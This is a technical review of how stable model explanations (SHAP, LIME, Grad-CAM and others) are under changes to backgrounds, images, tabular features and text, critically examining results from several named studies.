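Some people summarise the training data with k-means instead of drawing random rows. K-means groups similar rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre. The centres are nearly the same every time, and so are the explanations.

However, the explanations are then relative to the cluster centres, not the population. For a linear model, this makes no difference if each centre is weighted by the size of its cluster, because the weighted average of the centres equals the average of the data. For other models, it can matter a lot. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 to anyone with at least two missed payments and 0 to everyone else. In a cluster of four people, three have no missed payments and one has three. Their average risk is 0.25, but the cluster's centre has 0.75 missed payments, so the model gives it a risk of 0. If this cluster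 were the whole background, an applicant's three missed payments would get an attribution of 1 using the centre, instead of 0.75 using the four people.

Hwang and colleagues compared each type of background with a reference that used all the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 for k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of explanations with k-means and 6% with random rows. The neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the reference runs, which may have added to their distances, but the decision tree didn't have this problem.

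The k-means explanations were therefore consistent with each other but usually different from those computed from the full data. Running SHAP again can't reveal this error because it is nearly the same in every run. Averaging over several runs reduces the error from random rows but barely changes the error from k-means.

### Choosing a more representative background

Real rows can also be chosen to make the background more representative than a random sample. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) used kernel thinning, which looks for a small set of rows whose distribution matches the full data's as closely as possible. They call this "compress then explain". On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced Kernel SHAP's average error by 39% compared with random rows, and the error varied about half as much between repetitions.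 Across many datasets and explainers, random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows for the same accuracy.

The extra computing time is tiny. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second on a laptop, while explaining about 9,000 predictions with 128 background rows took 30 minutes. Using the full data as the background would have taken about 60 times as long.

Hwang and colleagues got weaker results with this method. The share of pairs with a different top feature fell from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but rose slightly on the other two datasets, from 4.4% to 4.9% on German Credit and from 5.9% to 7.3% on Diabetes. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data reference in 16% of explanations, compared with 6% for random rows. Baniecki and colleagues mostly measured the size of the errors, and smaller errors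 don't guarantee a stable order when the attributions are very close. Compression seems worth trying because it takes so little computation, but it doesn't replace checking the rankings.

Baniecki and colleagues also warn that someone could choose background rows to manipulate an explanation. A lender could do this by trying many random backgrounds, just as it could try many seeds in LIME. Committing in advance to a method for choosing the background would make this harder.

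### Getting more out of each coalition

If the background is fixed but the model has too many features to evaluate every coalition, drawing more coalitions or choosing them better reduces the variation between runs. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed paired sampling, in which Kernel SHAP evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of features that the coalition leaves out. Each feature is then present in exactly half of the sampled coalitions. On four datasets, Kernel SHAP without pairing needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, about nine times on average.

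Covert and Lee could prove an advantage for pairing only in a modified version of Kernel SHAP, and only under a condition that some models may not meet. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing also helps the regression version when the sample is large. The SHAP software already uses pairing, so most users won't gain anything by adding it themselves.

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes how likely SHAP is to draw each coalition. It first picks a size between 1 and d − 1, with equal probability for each, and then a random coalition of that size. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. Musco and Witter measured the errors on tree models, for which TreeSHAP gives the exact answer. On eight datasets, the squared error of Leverage SHAP was on average about half that of the SHAP software. Because the squared error is roughly inversely proportional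 to the number of samples, the SHAP software would need about twice as many samples to match it. Musco and Witter also proved that their method reaches a guaranteed accuracy with a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee on the attributions is weaker for models in which the features interact strongly.

Covert and Lee also estimate each attribution's standard deviation while Kernel SHAP is running, and stop sampling when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. They use the same estimates to compute confidence intervals and forecast how many more samples the calculation needs.

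Even when this rule is met, the order of two features can change between runs. If the attributions range from −0.2 to 0.3, the rule allows a standard deviation of 0.005. Two features with attributions of 0.055 and 0.050 would swap places in about 24% of runs if their errors are independent. The intervals also cover only the error from sampling coalitions. Their width would be close to zero for Give Me Some Credit with all 1,024 coalitions, even though a new background changes the top feature in 42.9% of pairs. Paired sampling and Leverage SHAP would not help with that change, because they also reduce only the error from sampling coalitions.

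### Reporting several runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the attributions vary over several runs instead of presenting a single run as the explanation. For Alice, five runs with random backgrounds gave this result:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
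| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of the loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Existing credit lines ranked second in one of the five runs, but a loan officer with this table would know not to tell Alice that they were a main reason for the refusal.

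Five runs take five times as much computation as one, but the extra predictions make the explanation more accurate. The value of a coalition is an average over background rows, and the Shapley values are weighted sums of those averages. If every run covers all the coalitions, the average of five explanations with 100 rows each is therefore exactly the explanation with all 500 rows as the background. A single run with 500 rows would take the same computation and give the same attributions, but it wouldn't show how much the attributions vary between runs. At the speed that Baniecki and colleagues measured, one explanation takes about 0.2 seconds, so doing five runs instead of one would add less than a second to a loan decision.

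Five runs are still a small sample. Hwang and colleagues treat a feature as part of a stable core if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs, a rule they offer only as an illustration. A feature that ranks in the top three in half of all possible runs would pass this test by luck about 19% of the time. Requiring 16 out of 20 runs would reduce that to about 0.6% but take four times as much computation.

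## Testing explanations of image classifiers

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM don't vary between runs on the same image, so any change in one of these maps must come from the image or the network. Researchers have tested such maps with random noise, with alterations they deliberately searched for, and with everyday effects such as compression and lower contrast. The maps often changed greatly while the label stayed the same. How much they changed depended on the resolution of the map, the type of network and how the researchers compared the maps.

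### Random noise and deliberate changes

Many later tests follow an experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues. They used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They drew 512 photographs at random from those it classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed explanations using a gradient map, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes the score backwards through the network by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image. They then altered the photographs slightly and checked how many of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000.

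In the baseline test, every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. For each of the three explainers, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. This overlap is still far above chance, since two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 photograph (50,176 pixels) would share about 2% of their top 1,000.

The maps also look more alike than the 30% figure suggests. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged and mainly affected small patches within them. If importance moves from one pixel to its neighbour, the overlap falls, but a doctor would still look in the same place.

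Deliberate changes of the same size disrupted the maps much more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for alterations that would lower the importance of the top pixels, move the map's centre of mass, or draw importance to a region chosen in advance. None of these alterations changed the label, and the network's confidence hardly changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the alterations made all three explainers highlight a cloud above the truck. Moving the centre of mass changed the look of the maps most, although the overlap and rank correlation scores were about the same as for lowering the importance of the top pixels.

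Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to alter, probably because the start of its path is fixed, so a small change to the photograph barely affects the gradients there. The maps also changed less for the small images of CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues had expected this from their curvature analysis, in which an attacker can change the map more when the image has more pixels. But they used a different network for CIFAR-10, so the number of pixels may not be the only reason.

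### Explanations that point to training images

Some explainers list training examples instead of pixels. Influence functions estimate how much the network's error on a test image would change if one training image had counted slightly more during training. Ghorbani and colleagues tested influence functions on a network that was 97.5% accurate on validation images, after training its last layer on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers.

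In one experiment, each of 200 test images was altered to reduce the influence of its three most influential training images. When pixel values changed by up to 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about the same size changed the influences much less, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8.

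In one case, the network became more confident in its correct prediction of "sunflower", but the training images that most influenced the prediction changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

### Five everyday changes

Cameras and software alter photographs all the time, though attackers never tamper with most of them. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's Feature Attribution Stability Suite uses five such everyday changes: a rotation by 15 degrees, a sideways shift by 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. They scored an original image and its altered version only if the model gave both the same label. The suite covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It includes three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and can use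 information from all of them when processing each one.

The table gives the average scores on ImageNet. GradientSHAP is a gradient-based version of SHAP. The Spearman correlations have been converted from the suite's scale of 0 to 1 back to their usual scale of −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

| Explainer | Structural similarity | Spearman correlation | Top-100 overlap | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
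| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

LIME's rescaled value of 0.58 is a correlation of 0.16 on the usual scale, so very little of the ranking of regions survives. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar instead take the 0.58 as a sign that the ranking survives fairly well even though the regions themselves shift.

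The suite does not measure how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same image, so some of LIME's instability may come from this variation. LIME may also divide the altered image into different superpixels.

### Why a coarse map scores well

Grad-CAM had the highest composite score on every dataset and network. It produces a map of 7 by 7 cells, and software enlarges this map to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse map filters out small local changes before they can affect the ranking.

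A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each pixel's attribution is the sum of a level shared by its whole cell and independent noise that changes whenever the image does. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the levels, two pixel-level maps have a correlation of 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, about the same as the correlation for integrated gradients in the table. Averaging over the 1,024 pixels in a cell divides the noise's standard deviation by 32, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + (2/32)²), or 0.996.

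Real attributions are messier than this, but the difference in resolution alone could produce a gap as large as the one between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. A fairer comparison would average the integrated gradients over the same 49 cells before measuring the correlation.

Grad-CAM's top-100 overlap is much lower than its correlation because the top 100 values make up less than 0.1% of the enlarged map. They lie close to its highest peak, so a small shift in the peak replaces many of them. The map is also too coarse to show which small detail within a 32-by-32-pixel cell the network used.

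### Retention figures that do not add up

The share of pairs that kept their label was very low for three of the five changes:

| Change | Average share with the same label | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.5% | 0% to 94.4% |
| Rotation | 30.9% | 0% to 88.1% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0% to 11.7% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | 0% to 9.0% |
| Sideways shift | 0.1% | 0% to 0.6% |

The figures by dataset are 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, each averaged over all networks and changes. These can't be averages of the results in the table, because even if ImageNet had the highest share in the table for every change, its average would be only 40.8%.

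Other numbers conflict too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that every score rests on at least 553 pairs. But the largest dataset has 40,000 images, and 0.6% of those is only 240, so no score for the sideways shift could rest on 553 pairs. They also give Grad-CAM's composite scores on ImageNet as 0.790 for the least stable network and 0.829 for the most stable, but they give the average over all networks as 0.722, which is below both.

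The tiny share for the sideways shift is surprising, because 20 pixels is only 9% of the image's width, and a network that recognises a dog would normally still recognise it after such a shift. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suspect that the cause is the black strip the shift leaves at the edge.

The networks' last layers are another likely cause on two of the datasets. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the last layer with a new one for 80 classes but did not train the networks on COCO. The predicted labels are therefore practically arbitrary, and a small change to an image can easily switch them. For CIFAR-10, they kept the layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and enlarged the images sevenfold. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, because the same layer processes both images in a pair. That is true, but the maps then explain ImageNet labels, which nobody would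 use for CIFAR-10 images.

The ranking of the four explainers is probably the most reliable result, because it was the same on all three datasets. The scores for shifts, brightness and compression need to be measured again with properly trained networks.

### When a map should move

If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a good map should still highlight the dog, so the highlighted area should also move 20 pixels to the right. Mathematicians call this equivariance. For an explainer φ, an image x and a change T,

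- **invariance** means φ(Tx) = φ(x): the map stays as it was;
- **equivariance** means φ(Tx) = Tφ(x): the map changes in the same way as the image.

An explanation should be invariant to changes in brightness, noise and compression, which leave every object in place, but equivariant to shifts and rotations, so it should shift or rotate with the image.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare φ(Tx) with φ(x) for all five changes. They mention that rotations and shifts break the alignment between the two maps, but their method has no step that moves one map back. It therefore counts a map's correct movement as instability. For example, if a map highlights a 30-by-30-pixel square and follows the dog exactly when it moves by 20 pixels, the old and new squares share 300 of the 1,500 pixels they cover together, so their overlap is 0.2. For a 20-by-20-pixel square, the overlap is 0.

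The missing realignment also favours Grad-CAM, because a shift of 20 pixels is smaller than one of its cells. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 26 pixels, which is also less than a cell. Integrated gradients maps can differ from one pixel to the next, so either movement misaligns nearly all of the map.

This undermines one of the suite's main conclusions, that geometric changes make explanations less stable than changes in brightness or noise. Excluding LIME, the composite score averaged 0.497 for geometric changes and 0.557 for brightness and noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that so few pairs survived the other changes that the comparison is mainly between rotation and noise. Correct movement of the maps could explain the entire gap.

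A better test would reverse the shift or rotation on the second map and compare T⁻¹φ(Tx) with φ(x), using only the part of the scene that both images contain. Rotating a map blurs its fine detail, so the test should also rotate the first map forwards and back. A Grad-CAM map is made of 32-pixel cells and can't move by exactly 20 pixels, so a shift of 32 pixels would suit it better.

*Evaluating Explainability*, which presents a framework for assessing explanations of medical images, says that explanations should stay similar after slight rotations and shifts, such as when a patient moves during a scan. It suggests measuring this with overlap or structural similarity, but both measures will give a lower score to a map that has correctly moved with the image unless someone realigns it first.

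### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of explainer affects stability more than the choice of network. In a larger comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues found that some explainers are stable on one network and unstable on another. They tested 13 explainers on eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made three slightly altered copies of each photograph and recorded the largest change in the explanation map, a measure called max-sensitivity.

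The table shows the averages for three of the networks. Lower values mean more stable maps. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are transformers, but in Swin-B each patch uses information only from patches in the same small window.

| Explainer | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 0.21 | 17.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.94 |
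| RISE | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 73.49 | 16.41 |
| Gradient map | 0.77 | 1.24 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | not applicable | 0.09 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image, while VarGrad computes their variance. RISE hides random parts of the image and gives more importance to the parts that were visible when the score was high.

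Grad-CAM++ was the most stable explainer on ResNet-50 and the least stable on ViT-B/16. Across the 11 explainers that work on all eight networks, the stability rankings for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have a Spearman correlation of −0.14. A test on ResNet-50 is therefore no guide to which explainers will be stable on ViT-B/16. The correlation between ResNet-50 and Swin-B, also a transformer, is 0.75, so the difference is not simply between convolutional networks and transformers.

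Nishankar and colleagues trace the problem with Grad-CAM++ to division by numbers close to zero. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions in the image, so random variations can cancel out. Grad-CAM++ weights each position by a fraction whose denominator adds up second and third derivatives. When every patch affects the class score through the same attention step, positive and negative terms in the denominator can nearly cancel, which makes the weights very large. In Swin-B, each position depends on fewer others, so this should happen less often. The results fit this explanation, since Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are almost equally stable on Swin-B.

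A few extreme photographs raise the averages. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 photographs, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had an average of 18.1, a median of 2.0 and a maximum of 523. The median is still about ten times ResNet-50's, so typical photographs are affected too. VarGrad's average of 73.49 on Swin-B also comes mostly from a handful of photographs. Nishankar and colleagues suspect that the noise VarGrad adds causes sudden jumps at the edges of Swin-B's windows, but they have not tested this.

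The repeat test also gave a very different result for ordinary Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, with an average of 0.27 instead of 1.94. The repeat test used a different implementation of Grad-CAM, and results also depend on which layer Grad-CAM reads. At 0.27, Grad-CAM is as stable on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, so its apparent instability on this transformer may come from the software.

Attention rollout had the most stable maps, but they contain little information. It multiplies the attention weights layer by layer, which tends to even out the differences between patches, and the resulting maps were nearly flat. The highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object in 64% of photographs, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout also doesn't use the class score, so it gives the same map for every class. RISE was the most stable of the explainers that work on all the networks. Its maps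 were even flatter, but their highest points were inside the box more often (73% on ViT-B/16).

Nishankar and colleagues explain the class the network predicts, but they don't discard altered photographs that get a new label. Some of the largest changes in the explanations could therefore reflect a changed prediction.

### Medical images

Medical images of the same patient can differ in contrast, noise and compression, even when the diagnosis stays the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues simulated these differences in images of skin lesions, which eight networks classified into seven diagnoses. Lower contrast hardly affected the accuracy of the four convolutional networks. The last two columns give the structural similarity between the explanation maps for the original and altered images.

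| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

ConvNeXt was equally accurate at lower contrast, but its Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. Some images may have changed labels even though accuracy stayed the same, and Repetto and colleagues compared the maps for all the test images. But with an error rate of 7% both before and after, at most 14% of the images can have changed labels. Even if the maps for all of those had a similarity of 0, the average similarity for the rest would be at most about 0.7. Most of the change in ConvNeXt's maps therefore occurred in images whose diagnosis stayed the same.

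This argument doesn't work for ResNet50 under JPEG compression, which lowered the model's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77 and the similarity of its Grad-CAM maps to 0.71. Up to 32% of the predicted labels could have changed, which would be enough to explain the whole drop in similarity.

Repetto and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad as the most robust explainer for convolutional networks, but their results suggest that its own randomness may account for much of the variation in its maps. For ResNet50, the similarity between the maps for the original and altered images was 0.62 with lower contrast, 0.61 with JPEG compression, 0.61 with speckle noise and 0.62 after a deliberate attack on the maps. Such different changes are unlikely to have almost the same effect by coincidence. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, so two runs on an unchanged image might also produce maps with a similarity of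 around 0.62. Repeating SmoothGrad on the original images would show whether the alterations had any effect.

The attack left every label unchanged and changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. It lowered the similarity of plain gradient maps to between 0.27 and 0.33, depending on the network. These maps involve no random noise, so the altered images must have caused the drop in their similarity.

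The stability of an explanation also depends on the combination of network and explainer. At lower contrast, ConvNeXt had the least stable Grad-CAM maps of the four networks but the most stable SmoothGrad maps. Elangovan and Ting found a similar dependence in chest X-rays when they fine-tuned the network instead of altering the image. For COVID-19 images, the regions that LayerCAM highlighted for InceptionV3 before and after fine-tuning overlapped by 0.72, but those that Grad-CAM++ highlighted overlapped by only 0.40.

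Simulated changes may be milder than a real change of equipment, which can also affect the diagnosis. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier with images from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments dermatologists use. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74% to 55% on smartphone photographs. The photographs showed different patients, so the test can't show how the explanation for one lesion would change between devices.

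Testing whether explanations change with the imaging device requires images of the same tissue from several devices. *SCORPION* (2025) provides these for microscopy, with the same tissue samples scanned on five scanners, which gives ten pairs of scanners to compare. It measures how well a model's predictions agree for each pair and reports the average and the worst pair. Researchers could test explanations the same way, by aligning the scans and comparing explanations only for pairs of scans with the same prediction.

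In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared explanations for real repeat scans, using a model that predicts people's cognitive test scores from brain scans. They explained each prediction by removing one functional network, a group of brain regions that work together, and measuring the effect. The network rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 between two halves of the same scanning session, but only about 0.61 between visits.

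The visits were typically two years apart, so some of the difference may reflect real changes in the brain. The 0.61 is also not very informative about the individual patient. Bhat and colleagues compared the result with randomly matched people and found that most of the agreement came from a pattern that nearly everyone shares.

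## Testing explanations of tabular and text models

When a value in a table changes, its feature stays in the same column, so the explanations before and after the change are easy to compare. Explanations of text are harder to compare because an edit can add, remove or reorder the words that the explainer scores.

Early tests on tabular data added random noise. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 people from each of three datasets, on income, bail and credit risk. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each person's data and required the label to stay the same. They compared six explainers with a control that assigned importance at random, and none of the six was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable, by 12.7% on average. But the measures don't separate the effect of altering the data from variation between runs, which matters for LIME and SHAP.

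### The same people with coarser ages

Patel's November 2026 study does make that separation. Patel rounded the ages in census data to the midpoints of age bins, without changing the random forest. Patel made six versions of the data, using three, five or ten bins that either had equal widths in years or held equal numbers of people.

Some of these changes are large. With three equal-width bins, an age of 41 becomes 29.2 and an age of 42 becomes 53.5. With ten bins, no age changes by more than 3.7 years.

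The table shows the results for the 120 people in the test. Each ratio is the typical change in the age attribution divided by the typical change between two runs. A change counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes between runs.

| Age bins | New label | SHAP change ÷ noise floor | Large SHAP change, same label | LIME change ÷ noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 59 | 94% | 3.2 |
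| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 73% | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 52% | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 17 | 90% | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 9.9 | 85% | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 2.4 | 45% | 0.10 |

At most seven people got a new label, and the median change in the predicted probability was never more than 0.0052. But the binning changed the SHAP attribution for age by a large amount for about half of the people or more, which someone who checked only the predictions would have missed.

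### How the controls change the result

LIME's explanations changed in all six of Patel's binned versions, but the change exceeded the noise floor, the difference between two ordinary runs, in only two of them, both with three bins. If one measures each attribution as a share of the total, only the version with three equal-width bins exceeds it. Without the reruns, Patel would have attributed all six changes to binning.

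The change in SHAP attributions exceeded the noise floor in every version, partly because the floor was only about 0.0004. Patel's repeated runs drew new coalitions but apparently kept the same 40 background rows. New background rows could have raised the floor a lot. Suppose the model is linear and a one-standard-deviation difference in age changes the predicted probability by 0.05. Two random backgrounds of 40 rows would then typically give age attributions about 0.0075 apart. That is more than the change from binning in five of the six versions, so a bank that draws a new background for each explanation might notice only the effect of binning in the sixth, which used three equal-width bins.

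A change can also exceed the noise floor and still be too small to matter. With ten bins, the typical change in the age attribution was about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. With three equal-width bins, it was 0.0215, or about two percentage points.

Binning hardly changed the rankings. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 for both explainers, and the median top-3 overlap was 1 in every version. Patel concludes that a reader who looks only at the top three features would see no difference. That holds for the typical person, but almost half of the people could have a different top three even with a median of 1. Age itself moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP with three equal-width bins.

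Patel proved that binning age in the masked inputs is exactly equivalent to binning it beforehand in both the person and the background rows, which affects how to interpret these numbers. The equivalence holds because each masked input takes its age from either the person or a background row. When Patel checked this on 12 people, the two calculations gave identical attributions.

The large SHAP changes are therefore not errors. SHAP was explaining a different input relative to a different population, so its attributions should change if the forest treats a 29-year-old differently from a 41-year-old. The study still shows that attributions can change considerably when predictions barely change. With three equal-width bins, the typical change in the age attribution was about four times the typical change in the score. The change in score can't account for all of that, so the rest must come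 from a change in the average prediction or from opposite changes in other features' attributions.

### Why SHAP responded more than LIME

As a share of the total attribution, SHAP's age attribution changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. One possible reason is that SHAP's attributions have to add up to the difference between the person's score and the average prediction. Suppose binning raises the score by 0.02 for a person and everyone similar to them, while the average prediction stays the same. The difference grows by 0.02, so at least one attribution must change. LIME's surrogate has an intercept, the constant w₀ in its formula, which is not part of the explanation. LIME can raise the intercept by 0.02 and leave every coefficient unchanged.

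The data fit this account. The correlation between the change in the age attribution and the change in the score was at least 0.42 for SHAP but only about 0.1 for LIME.

LIME's explanation may also have changed little because LIME smoothed over a real change in the forest. Binning turns the forest's response to age into a step function, and a straight line fitted across several steps has about the same slope as one fitted to the original curve. Within a single bin, however, the forest's output no longer depends on age, so a truly local explanation would give age a coefficient of zero. Patel suggests testing this by narrowing LIME's kernel until it covers less than one bin.

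LIME's usual quality measure, the surrogate's R², did not reveal the changes in attribution either. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all versions, including the one in which LIME's age attribution changed most.

Patel studied one feature in one dataset with one model, so the exact ratios probably won't hold in other cases. In a smaller test, Patel trained a second forest on ages grouped into five bins with equal numbers of people. The second forest's explanations differed from the original ones about twice as much as the frozen forest's did, although the two forests were almost equally accurate.

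### What counts as a small change to a text

One can change an applicant's income by five euros or by one cent, but one can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Language models convert words into vectors of numbers, and one can shift such a vector slightly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. The smallest edit to the text itself replaces a character or a word, and it may move the vectors a long way.

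Researchers therefore use edits that should preserve the meaning:

- **Synonyms** replace one word with another and usually leave the rest of the sentence alone.
- **Typos** hardly bother a human reader, but many models split an unfamiliar spelling into several pieces and process each one separately.
- **Paraphrases** can change the whole sentence, including its length and word order.

For text, similarity of meaning replaces numerical distance. People can rate it, or a program can turn both texts into vectors and compute their cosine similarity. Counting changed words is not enough, because adding "not" to "the acting was good" reverses the meaning. An unchanged label doesn't show that the meaning stayed the same either, because a model may give both sentences the same label despite the "not". A test therefore needs to check separately that the meaning and the prediction stayed the same.

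### Matching the words

Suppose an explainer gives the words in "Great film" attributions of 0.9 and 0.1, and the words in "A great film" attributions of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both explanations give "great" and "film" the same attributions. But a program that compares attributions by position will compare "great" with "a" and "film" with "great", which gives a cosine similarity of 0.11. Matching the words first raises it to 1.

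When a typo splits a word into pieces, researchers can add up the attributions of the pieces and compare the sum with the attribution of the original word. This suits SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions are designed to add up. The words in a paraphrase may have no good match in the original. If "I couldn't stop watching" becomes "It was gripping", the researcher has to decide which words correspond, and that decision affects the measured stability.

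### Replacing words with synonyms

In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues avoided the matching problem by replacing words one for one. They trained BERT and an older type of network, a BiLSTM, to tell positive from negative film reviews. From each of two datasets, they took 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words. For each important word, they used a dictionary to find substitutes with the same basic components of meaning, then chose the one that changed the explanation most without changing the label.

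The table shows the results for BERT after one replacement. SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. The gradient method here multiplies the gradient by the word's vector.

| Explainer | Spearman, SST-2 | Top-5 words shared, SST-2 | Spearman, SST-2, random word replaced | Spearman, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 3.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 3.45 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
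| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 3.14 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 2.92 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Gradient | 0.48 | 2.83 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

In one example, replacing "fine" with "refined" in a sentence about a film's "fine acting" changed which three words the gradient method ranked as most important. Replacing a random word changed explanations less than replacing an important one, but Yang and colleagues still chose the most disruptive substitute for the random word, so ordinary rewording would probably change explanations even less.

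LIME had the most stable explanations in this test, although it was the least stable of four explainers in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's test on images. LIME uses the words of a sentence as fixed units, but it may divide an altered image into different superpixels. Sampling noise can't explain LIME's lead, because it would normally make LIME look less stable. Yang and colleagues conclude that explainers that remove words are more stable than those that use gradients, but integrated gradients was more stable than leave-one-out in their results.

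Four postgraduates rated how similar the original and altered texts were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 3. For BERT on SST-2, the average was about 2.7 after one replacement and 2.1 to 2.2 after three. The explanations also changed more after three replacements, and some of that change may have been justified by the change in meaning.

Even a good synonym can justify some change in the explanation. "Terrific" is stronger praise for the acting than "fine", so it should probably get a higher attribution. Yang and colleagues required only the label to stay the same, so the score may have risen. A stricter test would compare only the words that weren't replaced, and only when the score also stayed similar.

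### A score that compares different texts

A study from April 2026 shows how easily a stability score can miss the question. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP explanations for BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They replaced words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, with a probability of 20% for each replacement. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of texts with the same label. On the SST-2 test data, it fell for all three models:

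| Model | Original texts | After synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0047 |

Sakib and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the explanations are sensitive to small changes. But the score compares explanations of different reviews, not the explanations of a review and its altered version. Every explanation could change completely without changing the score, as long as the new explanations resembled each other as much as the old ones had.

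The low values are probably a poor measure of the models' consistency. Sakib and colleagues describe no step that matches words, so the score seems to compare words by position, such as the third word of one review with the third word of another. This can give a similarity near 0.1 even when a model relies on the same word in both texts, as in the "great film" example. Comparing each review word by word with its altered version would answer the original question using the same data.

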